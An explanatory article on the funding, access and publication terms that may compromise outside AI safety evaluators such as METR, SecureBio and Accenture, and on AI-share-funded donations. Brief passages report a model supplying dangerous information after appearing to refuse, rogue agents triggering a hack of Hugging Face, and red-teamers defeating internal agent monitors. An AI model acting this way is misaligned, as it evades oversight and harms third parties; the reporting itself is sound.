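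An evaluator needs money, access to the model and permission to publish, and the developer can withhold any of them. An evaluator with its own funding still needs access, and its contract may require it to keep the results secret. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that there are only a few dozen evaluators worldwide and that no law requires developers to use them. The European Union's AI Act recommends outside evaluation for large developers but doesn't require it.

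### OpenAI's payment for FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark (a fixed set of questions for comparing models) of original mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians contributed, and some problems would take a specialist days to solve. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2 percent. FrontierMath measures ability rather than danger, but its history shows how a developer's payment can damage trust in a test even if nobody falsifies a result.

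OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 problems at the core of the FrontierMath benchmark, and it could see the questions and most of the solutions. The contract prevented Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's funding or access until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and said it had scored about 25 percent on FrontierMath. Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper the same day.

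Few people noticed the acknowledgement until January 2025, when a contractor for Epoch complained on the forum LessWrong that many contributors had known nothing about OpenAI's role. Epoch had asked them to sign confidentiality agreements and to avoid discussing the problems by email, so that the solutions wouldn't leak into any model's training data. It had told some of them that an AI company was providing money, but hadn't named the company. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, said that six mathematicians who had contributed significantly didn't know that OpenAI would have access that other companies lacked. Most weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known.

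Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised. He said contributors deserved to know who might see their work, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. He also disclosed that OpenAI had promised, but only verbally, not to train its models on the problems.

Epoch's main protection against misuse was a held-out set of about 50 problems. OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions, so Epoch could check whether a model did much worse on these problems than on the rest. Suppose a model scores 25 percent on problems whose solutions its developer has seen. If it learned nothing from those solutions, it should solve about 12 or 13 of the 50 held-out problems, and usually between 7 and 19. If training on the solutions inflated its score and it would otherwise score only 10 percent, it should solve about 5, and usually between 1 and 9. The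 held-out set would therefore usually reveal inflation this large, but a score of 8 would be consistent with either case, and a small inflation would be almost impossible to detect. A company that has the questions could also get around the protection by paying mathematicians to solve them.

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and Epoch ran its own test. The model scored about 10 percent, well below the figure OpenAI had announced in December. There were innocent explanations for the gap. OpenAI had probably used far more computing power in its test, the released model was different from the one tested in December, and Epoch used a newer and larger set of problems. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower score, obtained with less computing power, that roughly matched Epoch's.

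The gap shows how much a developer can change a headline score by choosing the test conditions, which is a reason to have someone else run the test. It is not good evidence that OpenAI trained on the solutions. OpenAI could see the solutions to most of the problems in Epoch's test, so training on them should have raised that score too.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors at the outset who was paying and who would have access to their work. OpenAI also paid for a harder set of 50 problems in 2025, and this time Epoch disclosed the arrangement and withheld the solutions to 20 of them. These changes address the secrecy, which caused most of the harm, but one of the companies competing on the benchmark still owns most of the questions.

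### Anthropic's payment to Accenture

Developers also pay for tests of their own models. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, has said that companies typically cover the cost when it evaluates their models, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. At the time, SecureBio's pandemic detection division was awaiting a decision on a large grant from the OpenAI Foundation. SecureBio nevertheless published some embarrassing findings, including that on several benchmarks GPT-5.5 appeared to refuse a dangerous question, then supplied the information anyway by answering a closely related one. The foundation later gave the detection division $17.2 million. One case can't rule out subtler leniency in other evaluations, but SecureBio criticised a company that was paying it and whose parent foundation might soon give it much more.

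A much larger payment followed in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for embedded evaluators, outside organisations whose staff work inside a developer with nearly the same access as employees. On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the evaluators will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment. Embedded evaluators in general can also observe models during training, talk to employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

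Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, more than twice the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. Neither company has said how much of its investment will be payment for evaluations.

Accenture already had other business with Anthropic. It helps companies adopt Anthropic's products and, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A harsh evaluation could therefore hurt sales of a product that Accenture helps sell. NPR noted that neither company's press release addressed this possible conflict of interest.

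On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter setting out minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists three: AI developers should not own or govern the evaluator, the two should have no other significant business with each other, and no payment should depend on the findings. Accenture plainly failed the second condition. There is no evidence that its pay depends on what it finds, although a firm that hopes to renew a contract has an incentive to please the client even without such a clause.

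Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was urgent, but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". This is a fair description of the problem, since in September 2026 there was no pool to pay for such work, and although there were several proposals to create one, none had yet taken effect. Starting with a system in which a company picks and pays its own examiner is also convenient for the company.

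Accenture has some advantages over a small nonprofit. It can supply many staff quickly, knows how businesses use AI, and depends less on any one client. Its revenue was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be about 0.3 percent of the total, whereas the same contract would make up nearly all the revenue of almost any specialist evaluator. But Accenture's incentives probably depend on its whole relationship with Anthropic, including the sales it hopes to make with Anthropic's technology, and outsiders don't know how much that is worth.

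### How much time evaluators get

In 2026 SecureBio agreed with OpenAI to test OpenAI's Astra model before its release. They settled on five business days, and SecureBio narrowed its plans to fit, but it got only four business days, or six days including the weekend. These details are public because SecureBio follows AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for outside testing. Evaluators who follow it answer questions about those conditions and about their own conflicts of interest. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

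The difference can matter a great deal for rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one of every 2,000 attempts at a task, a team that can run and check 200 attempts a day would have a 33 percent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once after four days, or 800 attempts (1 − 0.9995⁸⁰⁰), and an 86 percent chance after 20 days, or 4,000 attempts. A team with more computing power could run all 4,000 attempts in four days, but it would have little time to study a strange result and design a new test around it.

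SecureBio's experience seems fairly normal. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a nonprofit, said that companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal requirement would change this. Developers have a commercial reason to hurry, since each week of testing delays sales and gives competitors time to catch up. If an evaluator holds out for 20 days, the developer may release the model without that evaluator's test.

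Evaluators may also have to test a model with its safeguards on, so they learn little about what it could do if someone bypassed those safeguards. A manager at SecureBio considers control over access a much bigger source of bias than payment, because evaluators know that companies choose whom to invite next time.

### METR's independence from company money

The best-known evaluator, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), has tried to solve the payment problem by refusing all money from companies. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies whether developers might lose control of their most advanced AI systems. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Its income comes from donations, except for a small part from a contract with the European Union's AI Office. Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Britain's AI Security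 Institute. Even without company money, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*.

METR does accept free use of developers' models, for its general research and engineering as well as for evaluations, and describes the amount as significant. One of its reports acknowledged that this free use, together with its work on unreleased models, gives it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". With $71 million in new commitments, METR could presumably pay for much of its use of released models, which would remove one reason to be cordial. The more important reason would remain, because developers don't sell access to unreleased models.

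METR has also tightened its rule on gifts from company employees. It used to be open to donations from staff at AI developers, as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Employees whose wealth depended on a developer's success could therefore have provided nearly half the budget of an organisation that judged that developer. METR now says it cannot accept donations made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction. The ban does not cover outside investors, and some of METR's donors have links to Anthropic shares.

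Personal ties are harder to prohibit. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR weighs a person's "required skills and potential bias", NPR reports. METR says it reduces conflicts where it can and, in its reports on companies, discloses any that remain.

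METR may let someone with a tie to a company take part in evaluating it. If only two people at an evaluator understood how a company monitors its AI agents, and one of them was married to an employee there, a strict ban would leave the work to the other, with no colleague able to spot their mistakes. Weighing skill against bias might let both take part, as long as readers know about the marriage. Robin Bloomfield, whose background is in nuclear safety, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. He is right about a field this small, but the approach relies on METR to judge its own people, and an outsider reading a disclosure can't tell whether a better-qualified person without ties was available.

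David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser who had earlier attacked AI safety advocacy as a billionaires' project, questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR has disclosed some of these ties, but its disclosures don't show that any of them changed a finding.

METR's access has produced useful results. In March 2026 one of its staff finished a three-week attempt to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new weaknesses. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had succeeded in a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. METR also persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to take part in a joint review of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act without permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states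 that, except where noted, none of the companies removed anything important to its conclusions.

To keep companies' trust, METR controls what its staff say. Only researchers working directly on an unreleased model may know about it, and they refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda". Staff must base their comments on developers only on public information. They may compare two models' published results, for example, but outside official statements, METR asks them not to say that no company has anything close to a certain ability, because that could reveal what they have seen in private.

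These rules make it safer for companies to give METR access, but they also mean the public can infer very little from METR's silence about a company. METR staff have tried to dispel the idea that they officially oversee all the leading developers and would warn everyone if something alarming were happening.

### Who controls what evaluators publish

In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the private negotiations said that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October Anthropic seemed to have softened its position with some evaluators.

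The companies' main worry was that evaluators working inside their offices would carry secrets to competitors. One proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators at work, and another was to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Both would reduce the risk of leaks, but employees are less likely to speak frankly about their employer with a colleague in the room. An evaluator confined to a single developer also can't compare it with others, and has more to lose if that developer ends the arrangement.

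Both companies disputed parts of Reuters' account. Anthropic said that it did not accurately describe all of the company's discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. Anthropic reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got used to working together. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that it normally removed confidential information, and that evaluators could then say whether it had made major cuts.

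Their contracts can be stricter than these statements suggest. Reuters saw one that barred the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry, and a company has a legitimate interest in protecting its training methods. But the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For instance, if an evaluator finds that a new training technique made a model much better at hacking, the technique is valuable to competitors and also the best reason to expect the next model to be more dangerous. A clause that protects "confidential information" gives the company considerable power to decide whether to treat such a fact as a trade secret or as evidence of danger.

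Days after the first Reuters story, Anthropic published its own system. Reuters describes three tiers of access:

| Tier | What the evaluator can see | What the evaluator can publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrowly defined investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Findings without approval, though Anthropic can remove some details and the evaluator can publicly dispute the cuts | None named |
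| Third | Nearly what an employee can see | Much the same as in the second tier | METR |

SecureBio's first task under the system is to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will then consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. A trial period is reasonable for an evaluator that might mishandle secrets, but it means the evaluator has to please the company while the company can still block its reports. Outsiders will also be unable to tell whether an evaluator stays in the first tier because it was careless with data or because it was too critical.

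METR has much better terms with Anthropic. Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. METR also wants developers to allow private interviews with staff.

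Private interviews are useful only if employees feel safe. People dispute whether dismissals at OpenAI were linked to contact with outside evaluators, but either way, employees who suspect a link have a reason to say less. The researchers' public letter, which more than 200 people had signed by October, asked for protection from retaliation as well as for broad access and independent control of findings.

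An investigation at OpenAI earlier in 2026 shows how a developer can influence a report without having the power to veto it. AI agents running on OpenAI's models had gone out of control and set off a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood sent researchers to OpenAI to investigate. They planned to spend two days but needed six, spread over three visits. They got a more complete set of the agents' records only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in what OpenAI had given them.

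OpenAI then removed non-public information from the report by METR and Redwood, who also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing, stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

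This is unusually direct evidence of the pressure that access creates. No money changed hands, and the researchers' motive was public-spirited, since a report so harsh that no company invited investigators again might leave everyone less safe. Yet readers can't know how the report would have read without that worry. METR and Redwood deserve credit for disclosing this, because an evaluator that made the same compromises without disclosing them would have looked more independent.

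### METR's study of progress at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of that speed came from using AI to do the research. This was METR's most extensive published study of a single company, and it tested how much can still be published after a developer makes redactions.

Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, data on computing and training efficiency, internal staff surveys and about 15 interviews with key employees. In a few cases it withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes METR's report at length, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, while METR could disclose what access it had, that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

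METR published its findings on 5 November, estimating that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. The main public evidence was Anthropic's own index, which combines scores on many benchmarks and had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7. METR's was higher because it included new models Anthropic had not yet released, which no outsider could have done without access.

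METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. If the causes simply add up, AI would have supplied 80 percentage points of the 100 percent increase that a doubling represents. Without AI's help, Anthropic would have been working about 1.2 times as fast as before.

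The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that employees using the most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR considered the informal polls behind such figures very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because faster individuals don't speed up a whole company to the same degree. It also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks, so it may exaggerate progress on other work. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study and was not confident about this.

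The full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of the possible obstacles. Readers can therefore see the rise in the index but mostly have to trust METR on why it happened and whether it will continue. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, agreed that the cuts make it harder for others to check METR's conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the dangers METR described. The safety reason is serious, and a philanthropist or government might have made some of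 the same cuts. But Anthropic made them alone, and both reasons would justify exactly the same redactions, so nobody outside can tell which reason was behind any particular cut. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should see the full report and suggests a subpoena. A confidential reader such as Congress could check the evidence without giving it to competitors.

McCandlish also said that the study was separate from Anthropic's new programme of embedded evaluators and began well before it. The redactions are therefore not a fair test of the narrower limits that Anthropic has promised METR under the third tier. METR's first report under those terms, and whether METR objects to any cuts, will be a better test.

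### Is METR a meaningful check?

The writer SE Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on AI developers. Considerable evidence supports this view. METR can't delay a model's release, fine a company or demand a document. It works inside a company only by invitation, which the company can withdraw. It has toned down at least one report, partly to keep companies willing to invite investigators, and in November it published conclusions whose best evidence readers could not see. If the public believes METR is watching the developers, companies may also gain more trust than this level of scrutiny justifies.

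METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic in public. In May 2026 it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI doing AI research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the results were weak evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Its earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

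METR was critical again in November. After reading public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, it found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This criticism is stronger evidence of METR's independence than its headline finding that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast, which might have pleased some investors because the company was about to sell shares to the public. A company does not benefit in the same way from being told that its safety report was misleading. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

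The order of events also counts against the simplest version of Gyges's argument. Anthropic gave METR what METR called unprecedented access to its data about three months after the May review, and later gave it near-employee access. So METR did not lose its place after a critical review, at least at this company. Anthropic may have expected a well-known critic to make its claims more believable, but that would still give METR some bargaining power, since it could damage the company by leaving and explaining why. A less famous evaluator would have much less bargaining power.

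Whether METR counts as a check on AI developers depends on what people expect a check to do. METR has found weaknesses in companies' monitoring, corrected a public account of how fast AI is advancing and told readers where it lacked evidence. No outsider could have done this useful work without access. But METR cannot make a developer act on its findings, and there is no public case of a developer postponing a release because METR objected.

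## Donations that come from AI company shares

METR takes no money from AI companies, but some of its donors have links to Anthropic shares. Money from a developer's shares can reach a safety group without the developer giving anything. Someone who bought the shares, or received them as pay, can wait for them to rise and then give some to a foundation, or sell them and give the cash. The foundation then makes grants to safety groups. The size of those grants depends partly on the developer's share price, and some of the groups may test that developer's models.

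Investors paid the equivalent of $5.61 for an Anthropic share in March 2025 and $58.90 in May 2026, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. The company sold shares to the public at $83 in November 2026, and they closed their first day of trading at $97.17. By then, shares that a foundation had held since March 2025 would have risen 17-fold.

### Early investors

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Their spokesperson said they did so to avoid profiting personally, but the couple have not disclosed which nonprofit holds the shares, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

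Forbes estimated the stake at $500 million in November 2025 and later at no more than 0.8 percent of the company. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, so the stake would have been worth at most $14 billion by the later estimate. But if Forbes based its $500 million on the latest price investors had paid, $14.10 a share, the stake was about 35 million shares, which would have been worth $3.4 billion at $97.17 a share.

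The couple had given away more than $4 billion by late 2025, including over $600 million that year (Coacci, 2025, *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*). None of the published accounts links a particular grant to the Anthropic shares.

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. After the listing, Forbes estimated his fortune at more than $20 billion. In an online discussion, Tallinn described his policy as roughly investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argued that refusing to invest wouldn't stop well-known AI founders, who can easily raise money elsewhere, and that he gives more when he is richer. He also thought the world would need his donations most if AI advanced quickly, which is when his shares should do best.

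Tallinn accepted that it was fair to ask why someone worried about AI would invest in it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer from the same community, turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic, partly because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans and feared becoming biased in its favour.

So far, Tallinn's giving has been small compared with his fortune. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20–40 million in 2026, at most 0.2 percent of a $20 billion fortune, though Tallinn has said that about half of his giving doesn't appear in the fund's published lists. He said the difficulty of selling shares in private companies limited what he could give. Anthropic's listing should ease that problem.

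Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, also bought $500 million of Anthropic shares. Fortune (2025) reported that after FTX went bankrupt, its estate sold the shares for $884 million and used the money to repay customers.

### Anthropic's founders and staff

Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has written that he fears "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", according to Fortune (2026).

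The prospectus for the November listing gives the size of the founders' holdings. FutureSearch, which estimates the fortunes of people in AI, lists each founder's shares, and they add up to about 1.67 billion. Eighty percent of those shares would be worth $111 billion at the offer price and $130 billion at the first day's close. Before the prospectus appeared, Forbes had estimated each founder's stake at about 1.8 percent of the company, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, and Bloomberg had estimated it at less than 1 percent, according to NDTV. The true figure was about 1.4 percent. Forbes's estimate of Moskovitz and Tuna's stake could easily be off by as much.

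The founders have given little of this money so far. They can't sell their remaining shares for a year, and they aren't legally required to keep the promise. A donor-advised fund (an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants) holds another 4.6 million shares, which were worth about $450 million at the close of the first day of trading. Amodei votes those shares by proxy.

Anthropic's staff have already made some large gifts, which the company matches. For each share an employee gives to charity, Anthropic gives three if the employee joined early and one if they joined later, up to a limit. It recorded a $2 billion expense for matching the shares that staff donated in August 2026, and paid it in October with about 28 million non-voting shares. Staff therefore gave between about $670 million, if every donor received a three-for-one match, and about $2 billion, if every donor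 received one-for-one. The matching shares are a gift from the developer, even though employees choose the causes.

Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges that staff made before 30 September. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites a TechCrunch estimate that staff have pledged about $23 billion and that the match could add $53 billion. Both figures depend on the share price and on staff keeping their pledges. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

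The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund is a separate body that belongs to the company. It holds 5 percent of Anthropic's shares, worth around $80 billion, and its first commitment is $200 million to study AI's effects on workers. It may not spend its shares on political contributions or lobbying, according to The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*. A safety group that accepted its money would be taking a grant from an AI developer in the ordinary sense.

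Some of the staff's money will probably go to safety groups. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the February 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy, wrote that employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review the company. The policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. METR told Transformer in March that it took no money from AI companies' executives or from people it worked with directly on major risk decisions. It said it was usually stricter in practice. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from developers' employees.

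Critics expect these donors to favour groups that make Anthropic look responsible over groups that want to stop it. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because the grantmaker serves Anthropic's interests. That is possible, but a grantmaker could also turn down PauseAI US because it disagreed with the group's aims or methods, and Elmore has a stake in the matter. Nobody can yet compare the staff's grants with other donors' grants, since most of the money hasn't been given out.

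### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent stake in OpenAI is usually estimated at $130 billion, which corresponds to a company value of $500 billion. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, which would make the stake worth about $220 billion. OpenAI hasn't listed its shares, so this figure depends on what a few private investors agreed to pay.

According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, the foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, less than half a percent of that estimate. Much of this will go to health and other causes, and Manifund guessed $250 million for AI safety. The foundation also funds AI resilience, or preparing society for the harm AI might do. Coefficient Giving works in the same area, and its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in Smith's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon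 Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026) that the two organisations compare notes.

The foundation has a closer tie to a developer than Moskovitz or Tallinn does. It formally controls OpenAI, and nearly all its wealth appears to be its stake in the company. A group that tests OpenAI's models with the foundation's money therefore depends on a funder that oversees the company and gets richer when it succeeds. The foundation gave SecureBio a grant after SecureBio criticized an OpenAI model, which suggests that criticism doesn't automatically rule an applicant out.

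A fall in OpenAI's share price needn't make the foundation cut its grants unless it starts giving away much more of its wealth each year. If OpenAI lost half its value, the foundation would still have about $110 billion, enough to spend $1 billion a year for more than a century.

### What a fall in the share price does to grants

Suppose a foundation owns 0.8 percent of a company worth $1.75 trillion, has $10 billion in other assets, and gives away 5 percent of its assets each year. The first row of the table values the same shares at about a seventh of their current price, which is where Anthropic's shares stood in September 2025. The numbers are similar to those in the debate about Moskovitz and Tuna, but they don't describe any real foundation's accounts.

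| Share price | Other assets | Shares | Total | Yearly grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A seventh of today's | $10 billion | $2 billion | $12 billion | $600 million |
| Today's | $10 billion | $14 billion | $24 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Half of today's | $10 billion | $7 billion | $17 billion | $850 million |

If the share price halves, the foundation's grant budget falls by 29 percent, because the shares make up 58 percent of its total assets. Even then, the foundation can give away more than it could before the shares rose.

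New applicants could lose far more than 29 percent. If the foundation had already promised $700 million of its $1.2 billion in multiyear grants, it would have $500 million left for new ones. After the fall it would have $150 million, 70 percent less. It could spread the cut over three years by basing each year's budget on its average assets over the last three years. Grants would then fall to about $1.08 billion in the first year, $970 million in the second and $850 million in the third.

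TNW argues that if AI shares fall, the budget for checking AI will shrink just as the need for checking grows. Tallinn, by contrast, expects his shares to do best when AI is advancing fastest and his money is most useful.

Either could be right, depending on why the share price falls. If AI is less capable than investors hoped, safety groups will have less money but probably also less to worry about. If the price falls because a model has caused a disaster, or because a competitor with worse safety practices has overtaken the company, safety groups will lose money when they need it most. The fall could also follow an alarming report by an evaluator the foundation funds.

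### Kevin Bass's allegation

On 14 September 2026, a few days after Amodei called for embedded evaluators, the Substack writer Kevin Bass accused METR of depending financially on Anthropic's success. Bass (2026) claimed that Moskovitz had put more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock into his foundation, Good Ventures, and that this stock made up most of its portfolio. He said Good Ventures overwhelmingly funded a network of organisations that supported METR and also paid for alarming journalism about AI. He concluded that METR could not risk harming Anthropic, and he called for a Congressional investigation. The post drew nearly five million views.

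This chain is well documented in parts, but the rest is guesswork. Moskovitz has confirmed that a foundation holds the shares. But Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported that Good Ventures' latest available tax filing, which lists $10.1 billion in assets, doesn't name Anthropic. The filing groups private investments under general headings and may cover a period before the transfer, so it doesn't settle whether Good Ventures has the stake.

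Bass was probably wrong at the time to claim that Anthropic stock made up most of the portfolio. Forbes put the stake at no more than 0.8 percent of the company, which was worth $7.7 billion at the May valuation. With $10.1 billion of other assets, that would be 43 percent of the portfolio. At the price after the listing, the stake would be more than half, but only if it is close to Forbes's upper limit.

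Bass also said that the stock's value had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. He seems to have combined two different estimates, one of which was an upper limit. The share price rose about tenfold between March 2025 and May 2026, so a $500 million holding would have grown to a little over $5 billion.

There is little evidence for the next step, from Good Ventures to METR. Protos cites no grant to METR from Good Ventures or from Coefficient Giving, which is legally separate from Good Ventures but gets most of its money from Moskovitz and Tuna. Other donors may still give METR money that depends on Anthropic shares, but Bass gave no figure.

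His statement that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" is false on the available evidence. METR accepts free use of the company's models but no payment.

The link to journalism is the best supported. Coefficient Giving has made two grants, totalling $3.7 million, to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Tarbell acknowledged that, as of 2025, most of its funding had come from Coefficient, but says that donors have no control over its reporting. Tarbell publishes Transformer, which disclosed in its article on the staff's donations that Coefficient was its main funder. None of this shows that money from Anthropic shares paid for an article or that a donor changed one.

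Moskovitz replied, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." Berger wrote that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient Giving. A few weeks earlier, he had told Smith that Coefficient Giving was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". A commenter thought Berger's reply missed the point because Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president.

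METR does not seem to have answered Bass directly. In its conflict-of-interest policy, it says that it has never received payment for assessments that identify a company, which answers the charge about the payroll. It also says that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders", but this is only an aim and leaves open how far METR's donors depend on the success of AI companies.

Even if money did flow as Bass described, the financial pressure on METR could be slight. Suppose the foundation in the table supplied a fifth of METR's income, and a damning METR report lowered the share price by 10 percent. The foundation's budget would fall by about 6 percent. If it cut every grant by the same percentage, METR would lose a little over 1 percent of its income. If the shares became worthless, METR would lose about 12 percent, which would be painful but survivable. In that case, a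 group that relied on the foundation for 70 percent of its income would lose about 41 percent.

Two months after Bass's post, METR criticized Anthropic's public risk report. This is also hard to reconcile with his account. METR needs access to unreleased models, which gives it a stronger reason to be polite than any effect on its donors' wealth.

### Ties between donors, developers and evaluators

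Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the studies of industry ties in social media research, makes a more careful argument in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). He maps the links between AI companies, billionaires, charities associated with effective altruism, and members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations that released the open letter on embedded evaluators. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities help to create evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators.

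He gives the example of Page Hedley, who runs an evaluator called Guidelight. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked at a Georgetown research centre with effective altruist funding, and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. He also co-founded a forecasting institute with similar backing. These jobs are all relevant experience for an evaluator, which is partly why the pattern is so common.

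Bak-Coleman argues that whether an evaluator is independent depends on what a reasonable outsider would think, and he doesn't accuse Hedley or anyone else of distorting a finding. He takes this test from METR's own policy, under which staff ask whether a reasonable person who knew the full details of a conflict of interest would have materially less trust in the assessment. He asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with oil companies, a charity funded by their shareholders and an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures". Few people would trust that evaluator to inspect an oil company, however honest its staff were.

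This argument holds up against most of the objections to Bass's version because it doesn't require tracing a particular dollar or proving a motive. Embedded evaluators can reassure the public only if the public believes them, and outsiders can't see their good intentions.

But a line on a map of ties between a donor and an evaluator could stand for 2 percent of the evaluator's income or 80 percent. Bak-Coleman acknowledges some exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology, and says he used AI extensively to make the map and may have missed errors. The comparison with oil is also imperfect. Oil companies' shareholders rarely paid for early research on the damage oil does, whereas Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn were funding AI safety years before Anthropic existed.

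A strict version of the test would also disqualify nearly everyone. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so pension funds and university endowments will probably own some. An outsider would be unlikely to distrust an evaluator whose donor had 0.1 percent of its wealth in Anthropic, but might well distrust one whose donor had 58 percent. Bak-Coleman doesn't say what percentage is too high.

### Whether giving the shares away removes the conflict

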